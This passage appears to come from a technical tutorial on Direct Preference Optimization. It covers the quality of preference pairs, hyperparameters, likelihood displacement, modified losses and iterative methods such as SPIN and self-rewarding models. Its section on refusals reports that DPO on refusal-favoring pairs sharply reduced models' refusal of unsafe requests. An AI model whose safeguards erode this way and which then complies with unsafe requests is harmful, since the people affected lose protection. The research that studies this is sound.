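Better chosen responses raised the win rate by 10.7 points. Varying the rejected responses changed it by only 2.9 points, even though their average scores covered a wider range. Low-quality chosen responses from Open Assistant 2 lowered accuracy on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, from 74.3% to 66.5%.

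A further test varied the quality of the chosen responses and the score gap separately. With the chosen responses fixed, narrowing the average gap from 3.5 to 1.9 points lowered the win rate by 1.4 points, and narrowing it from 4.5 to 1.3 in another dataset lowered it by 0.8. Improving the chosen responses at a roughly constant gap raised the win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points. This is good evidence that quality matters more than the gap in ordinary datasets, whose responses come from several different models. It doesn't cover almost identical pairs, because even the narrowest average gap was 1.3 points.

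Pan and colleagues also consider a setup in which the chosen responses stay fixed while the current policy generates new rejected ones. They prove that, for small β, this comes close to SFT on the chosen responses, with a mild pull towards the reference model. Because the policy's probabilities must add up to one, pushing down every response in proportion to how often the policy writes it has no net effect on average. In their UltraFeedback experiment, this form of DPO reached a win rate of 37.6, compared with 35.8 for plain SFT on the same chosen responses.

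Keeping the rejected responses still helped, though. Ordinary DPO, with the worst responses as the rejected ones, beat SFT by 77.4% to 74.1% on IFEval and by 62.2% to 57.1% on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. Including the model's own responses in 10% of the pairs also helped. It raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen responses were the best available, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor.

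### β, learning rate and number of epochs

A reasonable starting point is a β of 0.1, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and one epoch (a single pass through the pairs). Pan and colleagues used this β and learning rate but trained for two epochs.

The learning rate sets how much each step changes the parameters. DPO needs a much lower rate than SFT. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used 2 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 6 × 10⁻⁷ for DPO. The right value also depends on the model. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 3 × 10⁻⁷ for Mistral 7B, 5 × 10⁻⁷ for Qwen 2.5 7B and 10⁻⁴ for Pythia 2.8B. Many trainers also vary the rate during the run. Pan and colleagues raised it to its peak over the first tenth of training and then lowered it gradually.

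A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model. A pair has lost about three-quarters of its initial weight in the gradient when its margin reaches 2, which requires a difference of 20 between the log-ratios if β is 0.1 and 200 if β is 0.01.

The batch size is the number of pairs that the model processes before each update. With 32 pairs per batch, one epoch on the UltraFeedback prompts takes about 1,300 updates. Pan and colleagues report ten seconds per update on eight GPUs, so the epoch would take about three and a half hours.

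Extra epochs need no new data, but they can make the model worse. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on pairs of Reddit summaries with β at 0.01. GPT-4 chose the trained model's summaries over the starting model's 51.8% of the time after one epoch, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four.

### The curves to watch

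Four measurements show how a run is going:

- **Loss.** It starts at 0.693 and should fall. A loss that stays there means that the model is learning nothing from the pairs.
- **Margin.** It starts at zero and should grow. A very large margin on the training pairs suggests that the model is memorising them.
- **Accuracy on held-out pairs.** This is the share of pairs kept out of training for which the margin is positive. It should rise above 50%, but it can't be expected to reach 100% if the judge's labels are noisy.
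- **Log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, plotted separately.** The rejected curve should fall. Ideally the chosen one rises or stays level.

The separate curves are necessary because the other measurements depend only on the difference between the two responses. In the table below, policy A is the worked example from the previous section, and policy B is what it might become after more training. β is 0.1.

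| | Reference model | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of chosen | −40 | −38 | −42 |
| Log-probability of rejected | −38 | −41 | −47 |
| Implicit reward of chosen | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Implicit reward of rejected | 0 | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| Margin | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.474 | 0.403 |

Policy B has the larger margin and the lower loss, but it generates the chosen response only about a seventh as often as the reference model.

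### Likelihood displacement

Policy B is a case of likelihood displacement, a term that Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) coined in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if those responses are much worse.

The probability of a chosen response should sometimes fall, because some chosen responses are poor and the ideal policy in DPO's derivation lowers the probability of any response with a below-average reward. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has often improved general instruction-following, so displacement is probably benign in many of those cases.

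#### Where the probability goes

Their simplest experiment asked models whether they agreed with a statement, with a single token as the answer. They trained each model on one prompt and one pair of tokens. When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes".

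To score possible next tokens, a language model represents the text so far as a vector (a list of numbers) and compares it with a vector for each token in its vocabulary. The closer a token's vector aligns with the text's, the higher the token's score. DPO moves the text's vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected one's. If the two tokens have similar meanings, most of what their vectors share cancels out, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the chosen token.

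Suppose each token is represented by only two numbers, one for negativity and one for emphasis. "No" is (2, 0), "Never" is (3, 1) and "Yes" is (−2, 0). "No" minus "Never" is (−1, −1). A step in that direction lowers the score of "No" by 2 and that of "Never" by 4, so the margin between them grows as intended. It also raises the score of "Yes" by 2.

A second effect comes from the way a model turns scores into probabilities. When training pushes one token down, it raises the scores of all the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so a token with a probability of 60% gets sixty times the increase of a token with 1%. Earlier work called this the squeezing effect, because probability collects on whatever the model already favoured. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured it in Pythia 410M, trained on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. Log-probability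 fell by 26.4 for rejected responses, 11.9 for chosen responses and 27.6 for unrelated responses, while it rose by 5.9 for the model's most likely outputs.

The size of the effect varies widely. Mouiche and Bahi found almost no change in the likelihood of the chosen responses when they trained LLaMA 7B on the same dialogues, and a small rise with UltraFeedback. But once a response's likelihood starts to fall, it tends to keep falling. In the summarisation experiment by Pipano and colleagues, 99.6% of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first epoch became even less likely in each of the next three.

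#### Why similar pairs do most harm

For whole responses, Chen and colleagues give a simple condition. Let *g* with the subscript "c" be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability, and *g* with the subscript "r" that of the rejected one. DPO gives both the same weight, so a small training step on the pair changes the chosen response's log-probability in proportion to

$$\|g_{\text{c}}\|^2 - g_{\text{c}} \cdot g_{\text{r}}$$

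The first term is the intended effect of raising the chosen response's probability. The second is the side effect of lowering the rejected response's probability, which is large when the two gradients point in similar directions. If the rejected response's gradient is 1.5 times as long as the chosen one's and their cosine similarity is 0.8, the side effect is 1.2 times the intended effect, and the chosen response becomes less likely. If the similarity is 0.5, the side effect is 0.75 times the intended effect, and the chosen response becomes more likely.

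Razin and colleagues had already derived a measure that makes nearly the same comparison without computing these gradients. Their centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score uses the vectors that the model computes at each position in a response. Writing *H* for the sum of those vectors, the score is

$$H_{\text{c}} \cdot H_{\text{r}} - \|H_{\text{c}}\|^2$$

A high score predicts a fall in the chosen response's probability. UltraFeedback pairs were sorted by this score, and models were trained on groups of 512 from different parts of the ranking. The higher a group's score, the further the probability of its chosen responses fell, and in the lowest-scoring group it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the falls. High scores were common when the rejected response was longer, which makes sense because more vectors go into its sum.

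#### An effect on refusals

The most worrying result is that DPO made models refuse fewer unsafe requests even though the training pairs favoured refusals. Razin and colleagues took prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, and had Llama 3 8B Instruct write two responses to each. They ranked refusals above answers and used a reward model to choose between two responses of the same type. After they trained the model on these pairs with DPO, the share of training prompts it refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For Gemma 2B, the share fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

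The models already refused most of the requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. Training lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another very similar one, and some of that probability went to compliant responses. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop in refusals, as did using pairs whose responses came from a range of other models.

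This is an extreme case, with a narrow set of prompts and a clear opposite to the chosen behaviour. But the pairs arose in an ordinary way. Any model that is already fairly good at a task will often produce two similar, acceptable responses, and DPO then treats one as the wrong answer.

### Changes to the loss

Several modified losses keep the chosen response's probability from falling. It is less clear that they produce better models.

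#### Adding a likelihood term

The most direct fix is to add an SFT term for the chosen response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)$$

α is hard to choose. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO* that the added term dominates with the common settings of β = 0.1 and α = 1. At the start of training, DPO pushes the chosen response up with a strength of 0.05, while the added term pushes it up with a strength of 1, and the imbalance grows with the margin. When they trained a small Qwen model for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback, the combined loss drove the probability of the chosen responses towards 100% and moved the model far from its reference. In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, adding an SFT term stopped the refusal rate from falling, but removing the similar pairs raised it more.

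#### DPO-Positive and Bounded-DPO

DPO-Positive changes the DPO loss only when the chosen response becomes less likely than under the reference model. It then subtracts a penalty from the margin. The penalty is a constant λ times the amount by which the chosen response's implicit reward falls below zero. With λ at 5, policy B in the table would have a penalty of 1.0 and a loss of 0.854. Policy A's loss would still be 0.474, so training would now favour A. But Cho and colleagues show that the loss can still approach its minimum if training only makes the rejected response less likely.

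Bounded-DPO limits how much training can reduce the loss by making the rejected response less likely. It replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with an average of the policy's and the reference model's. Even if the policy never writes the rejected response, this average is still half of the reference probability, so with β at 0.1 suppression can add at most 0.07 to the margin. Any further increase in the margin has to come from the chosen response.

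Cho and colleagues compared the four losses on Qwen 2.5 models. The table gives scores on IFEval and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems.

| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with likelihood term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

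Bounded-DPO came first on all three tests, but each configuration was run only once and most of the differences are small. DPO with the likelihood term and DPO-Positive each did slightly worse than plain DPO on one of the three tests.

#### Weakening the rejected term

DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a number below 1. Suppressing the rejected response then lowers the loss by less, but the true margin ends up smaller. With a multiplier of 0.5, policy A's adjusted margin is 0.35 and policy B's is 0.25, so A has the lower loss. With a multiplier of 0.9, the adjusted margins are 0.47 and 0.61, so B still has the lower loss.

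Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with multipliers from 0.5 to 0.95. Plain DPO scored 6.51 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.12 for a multiplier of 0.5, 6.74 for 0.9 and 6.44 for 0.95. On Qwen 2 7B, no fixed multiplier beat plain DPO, but some multipliers that changed during training did. Because the results are so uneven, some of the gains may be due to chance. In Mouiche and Bahi's tests on Pythia 410M, DPO-Shift reduced the fall in chosen responses only slightly, from 11.9 to 10.6.

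Mouiche and Bahi propose a multiplier that differs from pair to pair. Their method, Gate-DPO, sets it according to the average probability that the policy gives to each token of the rejected response. When this average is 0.2, the multiplier is close to 1 and training proceeds as usual. The multiplier falls to 0.5 at an average of 0.1 and almost to zero when the average is near zero, because pushing a very unlikely response down further teaches little and causes most of the squeezing. On Pythia 410M, the log-probability of chosen responses rose by 1.2 instead of falling by 11.9, and it rose in all eight combinations of model and dataset. AI judges preferred the gated models' answers in 52% to 69% of comparisons, but this is thin evidence of quality because it comes from only 30 prompts.

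Chen and colleagues instead rescale both halves of the update according to the lengths of the two gradients, so that neither overwhelms the other. For Mistral 7B, this raised DPO's average score on six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4. But the plain DPO run had evidently failed, since the model scored close to random guessing on two of the multiple-choice tests. On Qwen 2.5 7B, where plain DPO worked, the average rose only from 44.8 to 45.3.

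The results for SquaredPO, the loss proposed by Pipano and colleagues, are similar. It divides β by the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probability of each response, so the less likely a chosen response becomes, the more strongly the loss pushes its probability back up. After four epochs, its win rate over the starting model was 51.0%, while DPO's had dropped to 34.7%. After one epoch, DPO was slightly ahead, at 51.8% to 50.8%, and the two scored about the same on AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench. In that experiment, stopping plain DPO after one epoch would have avoided the damage just as well.

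## Running several rounds

Running DPO in several rounds keeps the preference pairs close to what the policy currently generates. With a good judge, this usually works better than one round on fixed data, but every round needs new responses and labels.

### Why a fixed set of pairs goes stale

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, describe two ways the pairs can differ from what the policy writes. There is a mismatch from the start if another model wrote the responses, and a further one develops during training as the policy moves away from the model it started as.

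Suppose a model learns from its first pairs to give fuller answers and then begins to repeat itself. Those pairs predate the repetition, so they may contain no repetitive answers for the judge to reject.

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, work out how much a given response can still teach. Let *P*(*y*) be the true probability that response *y* beats the responses it is paired with, and let *P*θ(*y*) be the probability that the policy's implicit rewards assign to the same event. Leaving aside side effects between similar responses, a small training step changes the implicit reward of *y* in proportion to

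$$P(y) - P_\theta(y)$$

At the start of training, the implicit rewards give a response that wins 80% of its comparisons only a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 0.3. Once they give it a 78% chance, the gap is 0.02 and the policy has almost nothing left to learn from it. A response that never appears in the data gets no direct update, however often the policy now generates it.

Guo and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to summarise Reddit posts, using either fixed preference pairs or new pairs at every step. The model trained on fixed pairs had a win rate over its starting point that fell sharply after about 3,500 training steps. The win rate kept rising with new pairs, and overtook that of the fixed-pair model after 4,000 steps.

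### The loop and its choices

Nearly all the multi-round methods follow the same loop:

1. Collect prompts, either new ones or those from the previous round.
2. Have a model write responses. This is usually the latest policy, but one response in each pair can come from a person or another model.
3. Have a judge score or compare the responses. The judge can be a reward model, another language model or the policy itself.
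4. Form the pairs. A common choice is to keep the best and worst response to each prompt. Trainers can also add pairs from earlier rounds.
5. Choose the weights from which training starts, either those of the latest policy or those of the original supervised model.
6. Choose the reference model, which can also be the latest policy or the original one.
7. Train with the DPO loss and return to step 1 with the new policy.

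*Some things are more CRINGE than others* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced iterative DPO with a separate reward model as judge. Three variants followed within about two months. Guo and colleagues used a language model as the judge. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN, which needs no judge because it always prefers an existing answer to the policy's own. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) had the policy judge its own responses.

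| Method | Responses to each prompt | Judge | Pairs | Training starts from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO (Xu and colleagues) | Four from the latest policy | Fixed reward model | Best against worst, plus the original human-labelled pairs | Supervised model |
| Online DPO (Guo and colleagues) | Two from the current policy, at every step | Separate language model | The two responses | Latest policy |
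| SPIN (Chen and colleagues) | One from the latest policy, one from the fine-tuning dataset | None | Dataset answer always chosen, plus the previous round's pairs | Latest policy |
| Self-Rewarding (Yuan and colleagues) | Four from the latest policy | The policy itself | Best against worst, without ties | Latest policy |

The methods also differ in their reference model. Guo and colleagues keep the supervised model throughout, so the KL penalty always measures the distance from the same point. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) do the same in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, where their version of iterative DPO takes its labels from people or an external reward model. SPIN uses the latest policy as the reference, which lets the model move further with each round. *BPO* (2024) also argues against a fixed reference and keeps the policy close to whichever model wrote the current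 training responses.

Xiong and colleagues add that sampling from the latest policy may not be enough. If the policy rarely produces a good kind of answer, the judge rarely scores one, so they also sample from variants of the policy to get a wider range of answers. Starting from a supervised 7-billion-parameter model, their method reached a win rate of 34.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0.

The gain from a second round was modest in the original experiment. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 7B on 10,000 demonstrations, then trained it with DPO on 10,000 human-labelled pairs. This raised its win rate against Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, from 36.7% to 50.2%. For the second round, they had the DPO-trained model write responses to 20,000 more prompts, scored the responses with a reward model, and restarted DPO from the supervised model on the old and new pairs together. The win rate rose to 53.6%.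 Some of that increase may come from the additional prompts rather than from using responses written by the DPO-trained model.

Published experiments tend to stop after two to four rounds, so there is little evidence about longer runs. Meta used several rounds of DPO for Llama 3 in 2024, while the more recent Olmo 3 recipe has a single DPO stage.

### Online DPO with an AI judge

Online DPO shortens each round to one training step. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, the smallest PaLM 2 model wrote two responses to each of 128 prompts, and the largest one chose between them. It compared each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the results to cancel any bias towards the first or second response. After one update, the smallest model wrote new responses.

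Human raters strongly preferred the online model's responses to those of offline DPO. For summaries, they chose the online model's version 64% of the time and the offline model's 8%, with the rest tied. The online model also won by 59% to 20% on helpfulness and by 60% to 4% on harmlessness. Guo and colleagues picked the best checkpoint from each run, so stopping offline training early would not have closed the gap. Online training made the responses longer, but raters still scored them higher than offline responses of similar length.

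In this comparison, the offline model learned from human labels on old responses, while the online model learned from a large AI judge's labels on new ones, so both the labeller and the responses changed. The experiments with smaller judges help separate the two effects. The table shows how often online DPO's summaries won, with Gemini Pro as the evaluator.

| Size of the judge | Against the supervised model | Against offline DPO |
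|---|---|---|
| Extra small (same as the policy) | 82.3 | 35.8 |
| Small | 86.9 | 46.7 |
| Large | 95.2 | 82.1 |

When the judge was no larger than the policy, online DPO still improved the model but did worse than offline DPO with human labels. Human raters scored the two almost equally, at 3.41 and 3.46 out of five respectively. Fresh responses can therefore roughly make up for a weaker judge, but the large advantage in the main experiment required a strong judge.

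When a fixed reward model replaced the large language model as the judge, the resulting policy won fewer than 30% of comparisons with the original online model. Guo and colleagues suspect that the reward model became less accurate as the policy's responses moved away from its training data. Another advantage of a language model judge is that trainers can change its criteria by rewriting its instructions. When the instructions specified "helpful and very short" responses, the average length fell from about 120 tokens to 40, but quality also fell.

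*Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) criticises online DPO for reducing the judge's assessment to a choice between two responses. It instead has the judge score each response, so the scores also show how much better one is than the other.

### SPIN and the limit set by its data

SPIN needs only a supervised fine-tuning dataset. For each prompt, the answer in the dataset is the chosen response and the latest policy's own answer is the rejected one. Writing π with the subscript *t* for the policy after round *t*, the loss for one prompt is

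$$-\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{data}} \mid x)}{\pi_t(y_{\text{data}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{own}} \mid x)}{\pi_t(y_{\text{own}} \mid x)} \right)$$

This is the DPO loss with the latest policy as the reference. Chen and colleagues call it self-play because they derive it from a game between two versions of the model, in which the new version learns to distinguish dataset answers from the old version's answers.

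If training minimised this loss exactly, the earlier formula for DPO's best policy would give

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x) \left( \frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} \right)^{1/\beta}$$

Once the policy's answers have the same distribution as the dataset's, the policy stops changing.

The proof relies on symmetry. If the policy's answers have exactly the same distribution as the dataset's, every pair is as likely to occur with the chosen and rejected answers swapped. A new policy with a margin of 1 on the original pair has a margin of −1 on the swapped pair. The two losses are 0.313 and 1.313, which average 0.813. Leaving both margins at zero gives a loss of 0.693, so any nonzero margin raises the average loss.

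Single pairs still produce updates at this point, since each has a weight of 0.5. The updates cancel out only on average, so what remains in a finite dataset is noise. (When the policy writes both responses, a related problem can arise as they grow alike.)

The formula also shows that a small β can make the policy overshoot. Suppose 60% of the answers in the dataset are A and 40% are B, while the policy writes each half the time. The next policy matches the data exactly if β is 1, writes A 52% of the time if β is 5, and writes A 98% of the time if β is 0.1. Another exact round at 0.1 would bring A down to almost zero. Real training stops well short of these optima, but the risk of overshooting is still a good reason to raise β as the policy approaches the data. Chen and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5.0 in their last round.

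The SPIN experiments started from a version of Mistral 7B that had already been supervised fine-tuned on UltraChat, a collection of synthetic dialogues, and used 50,000 prompts from the same collection. Over four rounds, the model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 60.80, 62.12, 62.97 and 63.16. Further supervised training on the same data lowered the score to 57.23. Training for more epochs on the first round's pairs did not match the gain from a second round, so the new responses helped.

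The gains fell from 2.66 points in the first round to 0.19 in the fourth, as the theory predicts. But the training settings must have contributed, because the last two rounds used a fifth of the earlier learning rate and the fourth used a β fifty times as large. The model could still improve, since DPO on about 62,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4 then raised the average to 64.05.

Chen and colleagues describe the chosen answers as human, but OpenAI's Turbo models generated UltraChat's dialogues, so the model in this experiment was learning to imitate stronger models. Whether people or models wrote the answers, SPIN cannot make the policy better than the answers in its dataset, a limit that Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

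### Self-Rewarding Language Models

Yuan and colleagues used a single model, Llama 2 70B, to both write answers and judge them, hoping it would get better at both. They wanted to avoid relying on a fixed set of good answers or a fixed reward model.

#### Teaching the model to judge

The seed data came from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations written and ranked by volunteers. Yuan and colleagues took 3,200 highly rated examples of instructions with responses. They also made 1,630 examples of judging by having a supervised model assess and score each response, then keeping the assessments whose scores agreed with the human ranking. Because the model gave many responses a 4, they removed some of the examples with that score.

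The judging prompt asks for a score out of five, built up one point at a time:

- one point if the response is relevant and gives some information
- another if it deals with a substantial part of the question
- a third if it answers the basic elements in a useful way
- a fourth if it is clear, comprehensive and well organised, and written from an AI assistant's perspective
- a fifth if it is expertly tailored to the question, with nothing superfluous

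The model writes a short justification before giving the total. Before any training on judging examples, the supervised model agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs with this prompt, but on only 26.6% with a prompt that described the five scores as separate grades.

#### Three models in sequence

Supervised fine-tuning on the seed data produced the first model, M1. A separate Llama 2 chat model then generated new prompts, and M1 generated four responses to each. M1 scored every response three times, and the researchers averaged the scores. They paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest and dropped prompts where the scores were equal. DPO on these pairs produced M2. The researchers then repeated the process with M2 generating and scoring the responses, and this second and final round of DPO produced M3.

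| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Supervised, on seed data | DPO on 3,964 pairs from M1 | DPO on 6,942 pairs from M2 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate (%) | 9.94 | 15.38 | 20.44 |
| Average response length (M1 = 1) | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| MT-Bench score | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| Agreement with human rankings (% of pairs) | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| GSM8K accuracy (%) | 60.27 | 59.29 | 57.70 |

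The AlpacaEval win rate doubled over the two rounds. In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, M2 beat M1 by 55.5% to 11.7%, and M3 beat M2 by 47.7% to 12.5%. The researchers' own blind ratings on 50 prompts showed the same trend. Pairs were also necessary, since adding only the high-scoring responses as supervised examples did not help.

Length makes the size of the improvement hard to judge. These are plain win rates, without the correction for length that later became standard, and M3's responses were more than twice as long as M1's. Accuracy on GSM8K and several other tests of knowledge and reasoning fell slightly. On MT-Bench, the gains in maths, code and reasoning were smaller than in writing and the humanities. Yuan and colleagues think the model mostly learned to make better use of its existing knowledge. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses the weakness in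 maths by having the model judge individual reasoning steps instead of whole responses.

The model's judging improved too, but most of that improvement came before DPO. The supervised judging examples raised agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%, and the two rounds of DPO added another 3 points, even though the new pairs contained no examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model that follows instructions better also follows the judging prompt better. However, among responses the model gave a perfect score, the share that humans also ranked highest rose from 41.5% to 44.3% and then fell to 43.2%.

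The model labelled its own training pairs, but the decision of when to stop each DPO run relied on an outside model, Claude 2, which compared successive checkpoints on 253 validation prompts. Later methods, including Meta-Rewarding and CREAM, focus on making the model a more reliable judge of its own outputs.

#### Rewarding what the model already finds likely

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simpler version without a judging prompt, in which a response's reward is its log-probability under the current policy. With the current policy also serving as the reference and β at 1, the best next policy is

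$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^2$$

If the model writes one answer 60% of the time and a second answer 40% of the time, three exact rounds raise the first answer's share to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. This helps if the model's most likely answer is usually its best one, but otherwise it reinforces a mistake. A judging prompt can do better when the model rates a good answer highly but seldom writes it.

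### Several rounds against one

In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) compared offline and iterative DPO under more controlled conditions. They used 4,700 prompts from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, each with two existing responses. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the "true" preferences for both training and evaluation.

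Offline DPO trained Pythia 2.8B directly on these pairs. For iterative DPO, the researchers first trained a preference model of the same size on the same pairs. They then ran three rounds, each with a different third of the prompts. The policy wrote eight responses to each prompt, and the preference model picked the best and worst.

The table gives the average of two win rates, one against the starting model and one against the chosen responses in the dataset. For the last two columns, the researchers randomly reversed 30% or 45% of the original labels.

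| Method | Correct labels | 30% reversed | 45% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.26 | 49.13 | 37.62 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 41.24 | 40.85 | 19.34 |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 61.84 | 44.15 | 12.80 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 72.69 | 54.40 | 11.33 |
| DP3O | 67.95 | 59.60 | 39.89 |

With correct labels, iterative DPO finished 9.4 points ahead of offline DPO, although it took the lead only in the third round. Both methods had the same prompts and original labels, so the advantage did not come from extra preference data.

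#### Preference distillation

Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the advantage to the separate preference model, which was better than DPO's implicit reward at picking the best and worst of up to 16 responses and less prone to memorising errors. When they trained the policy and the preference model on randomly reversed labels, the policy learned the random labels perfectly, while the preference model did no better than guessing. This agrees with the earlier finding by Swamy and colleagues that a reward model predicts preferences better than the policy's own probabilities do.

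Their own method, DP3O, uses the preference model without sampling new responses. The preference model estimates how likely the chosen response in each existing pair was to win. Training uses a mixture of this probability and the original label, so the signal distinguishes a narrow win from a clear one. If the estimate is 70% and the label has no weight, the policy's margin settles at 0.85, whereas ordinary DPO would keep training the policy to increase it.

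DP3O closed about half the gap between offline and iterative DPO. The rest of the gap may well come from iterative DPO's fresh responses, which DP3O does not use. On AlpacaEval 2.0, Mistral 7B reached a length-controlled win rate of 17.6% with DP3O, compared with 15.1% with offline DPO.

#### Extra cost

Offline DPO took 0.92 hours in this experiment, DP3O 1.55 hours and iterative DPO 2.67 hours. Iteration nearly tripled the training time, even with the number of prompts held constant. The share of time spent generating and judging responses depends on the method. SPIN needs no judge, and generating 50,000 responses took 1.45 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 4.3 to 8.6 hours of training per round. Self-Rewarding needs four responses and twelve judgements for every prompt.

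Online DPO needs the most labels. Guo and colleagues noticed a clear change in the model's behaviour after about 2,000 steps, or 256,000 pairs. At the prices Lambert estimates, labelling those pairs would cost at least $256,000 with humans and under $2,560 with AI, which is why nearly all online training relies on automatic judges.

#### When more rounds make the model worse

Iteration also repeats the judge's errors. With 30% of the labels reversed, iterative DPO did better than offline DPO after three rounds. With 45% reversed, the preference model had little reliable information to learn from, and the policy got worse in every round. By the third round, it won 16.8% of comparisons with the starting model, while offline DPO on the same labels won 52.1%.

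## Why chosen and rejected responses grow alike

In self-rewarding training, both responses in a pair come from the latest policy, so as the policy improves, its worst answer to a prompt improves along with its best. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that over four rounds with Llama 3.1 8B, the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses shrank to about a ninth of its original size.

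Each round used 5,000 new prompts, and the policy scored its own responses out of five to select the best and worst. GPT-4o-mini then rescored the selected pairs so that the same model judged every round. The researchers also compared the vectors that the policy's last layer computed for the two responses in each pair. The cosine similarity of these vectors, a measure of how closely their directions match, rose as the gap between the responses' scores fell.

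The figure of nine probably overstates how much the responses converged. The five-point scale has a ceiling, so the scores may not capture differences between very good answers. The policy also selected the pairs, and if its judgements drifted from GPT-4o-mini's, the gap would shrink even if its responses varied as much as before. The rise in similarity suggests that the responses did converge, although poorer selection would also raise it somewhat.

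### The gradient bound

Wang and colleagues argue that this convergence makes the DPO gradient vanish. The gradient is a weight multiplied by the difference between the gradients of the two log-probabilities. Writing *h* for the model's internal representation of a response, their theorem puts a limit on that difference:

$$\big\| \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x) \big\| \le C \, \| h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}} \|$$

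The proof treats the gradient of a response's log-probability as a smooth function of the response's representation. Between two points, such a function can change by at most *C* times the distance between them, where *C* is its steepest slope along the line joining them. If the distance goes to zero and *C* stays bounded, the DPO gradient also goes to zero.

*C* is finite for any one pair, but it depends on the pair and on the current model, and the theorem does not rule out its growing. If the distance fell to a tenth of its value while *C* rose tenfold, the limit would be unchanged. Wang and colleagues report neither *C* nor the size of the gradients.

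The proof also assumes a smooth, one-to-one map between responses and points in a continuous space. Text is discrete, and no response lies halfway between "yes" and "yeah". The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the model's token scores is 1 − p in that token's entry and −p in every other entry, where p is the probability of the entry's own token. If "yes" and "yeah" are one-token responses to the same prompt, subtracting the gradient for "yeah" from the gradient for "yes" cancels the probabilities and leaves +1 for "yes", −1 for "yeah" and 0 for every other token. The length of this difference is √2, or about 1.41, however similar the two words are in meaning.

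Part of the gradient does shrink for near-synonyms. The gradient that reaches the layers below the output is proportional to the difference between the two tokens' vectors, so it is small if the vectors are close. The theorem may therefore describe a real tendency in much of the network, but it does not prove that learning stops.

#### The weight and the optimiser

The other factor in the gradient, the weight, does not shrink when pairs become similar. At the start of any round that uses the latest policy as its reference, including the first, the margin is exactly zero and the weight is 0.5 for every pair. A margin near zero, which Wang and colleagues list among the symptoms of convergence, can therefore occur without convergence. Any loss of signal has to come from the difference between the two gradients.

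Even a much smaller difference need not mean smaller steps. Adam, a standard optimiser for language models, divides each parameter's gradient by a running measure of its recent size. If all the gradients are nine times smaller, so is the divisor, and the steps stay about the same length. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, model Adam as a rescaling of each coordinate and prove that this does not move the points where training comes to rest, although the proof leaves out momentum and the noise in sampled gradients. The share of the gradient that reflects quality rather than noise matters more than the gradient's size.

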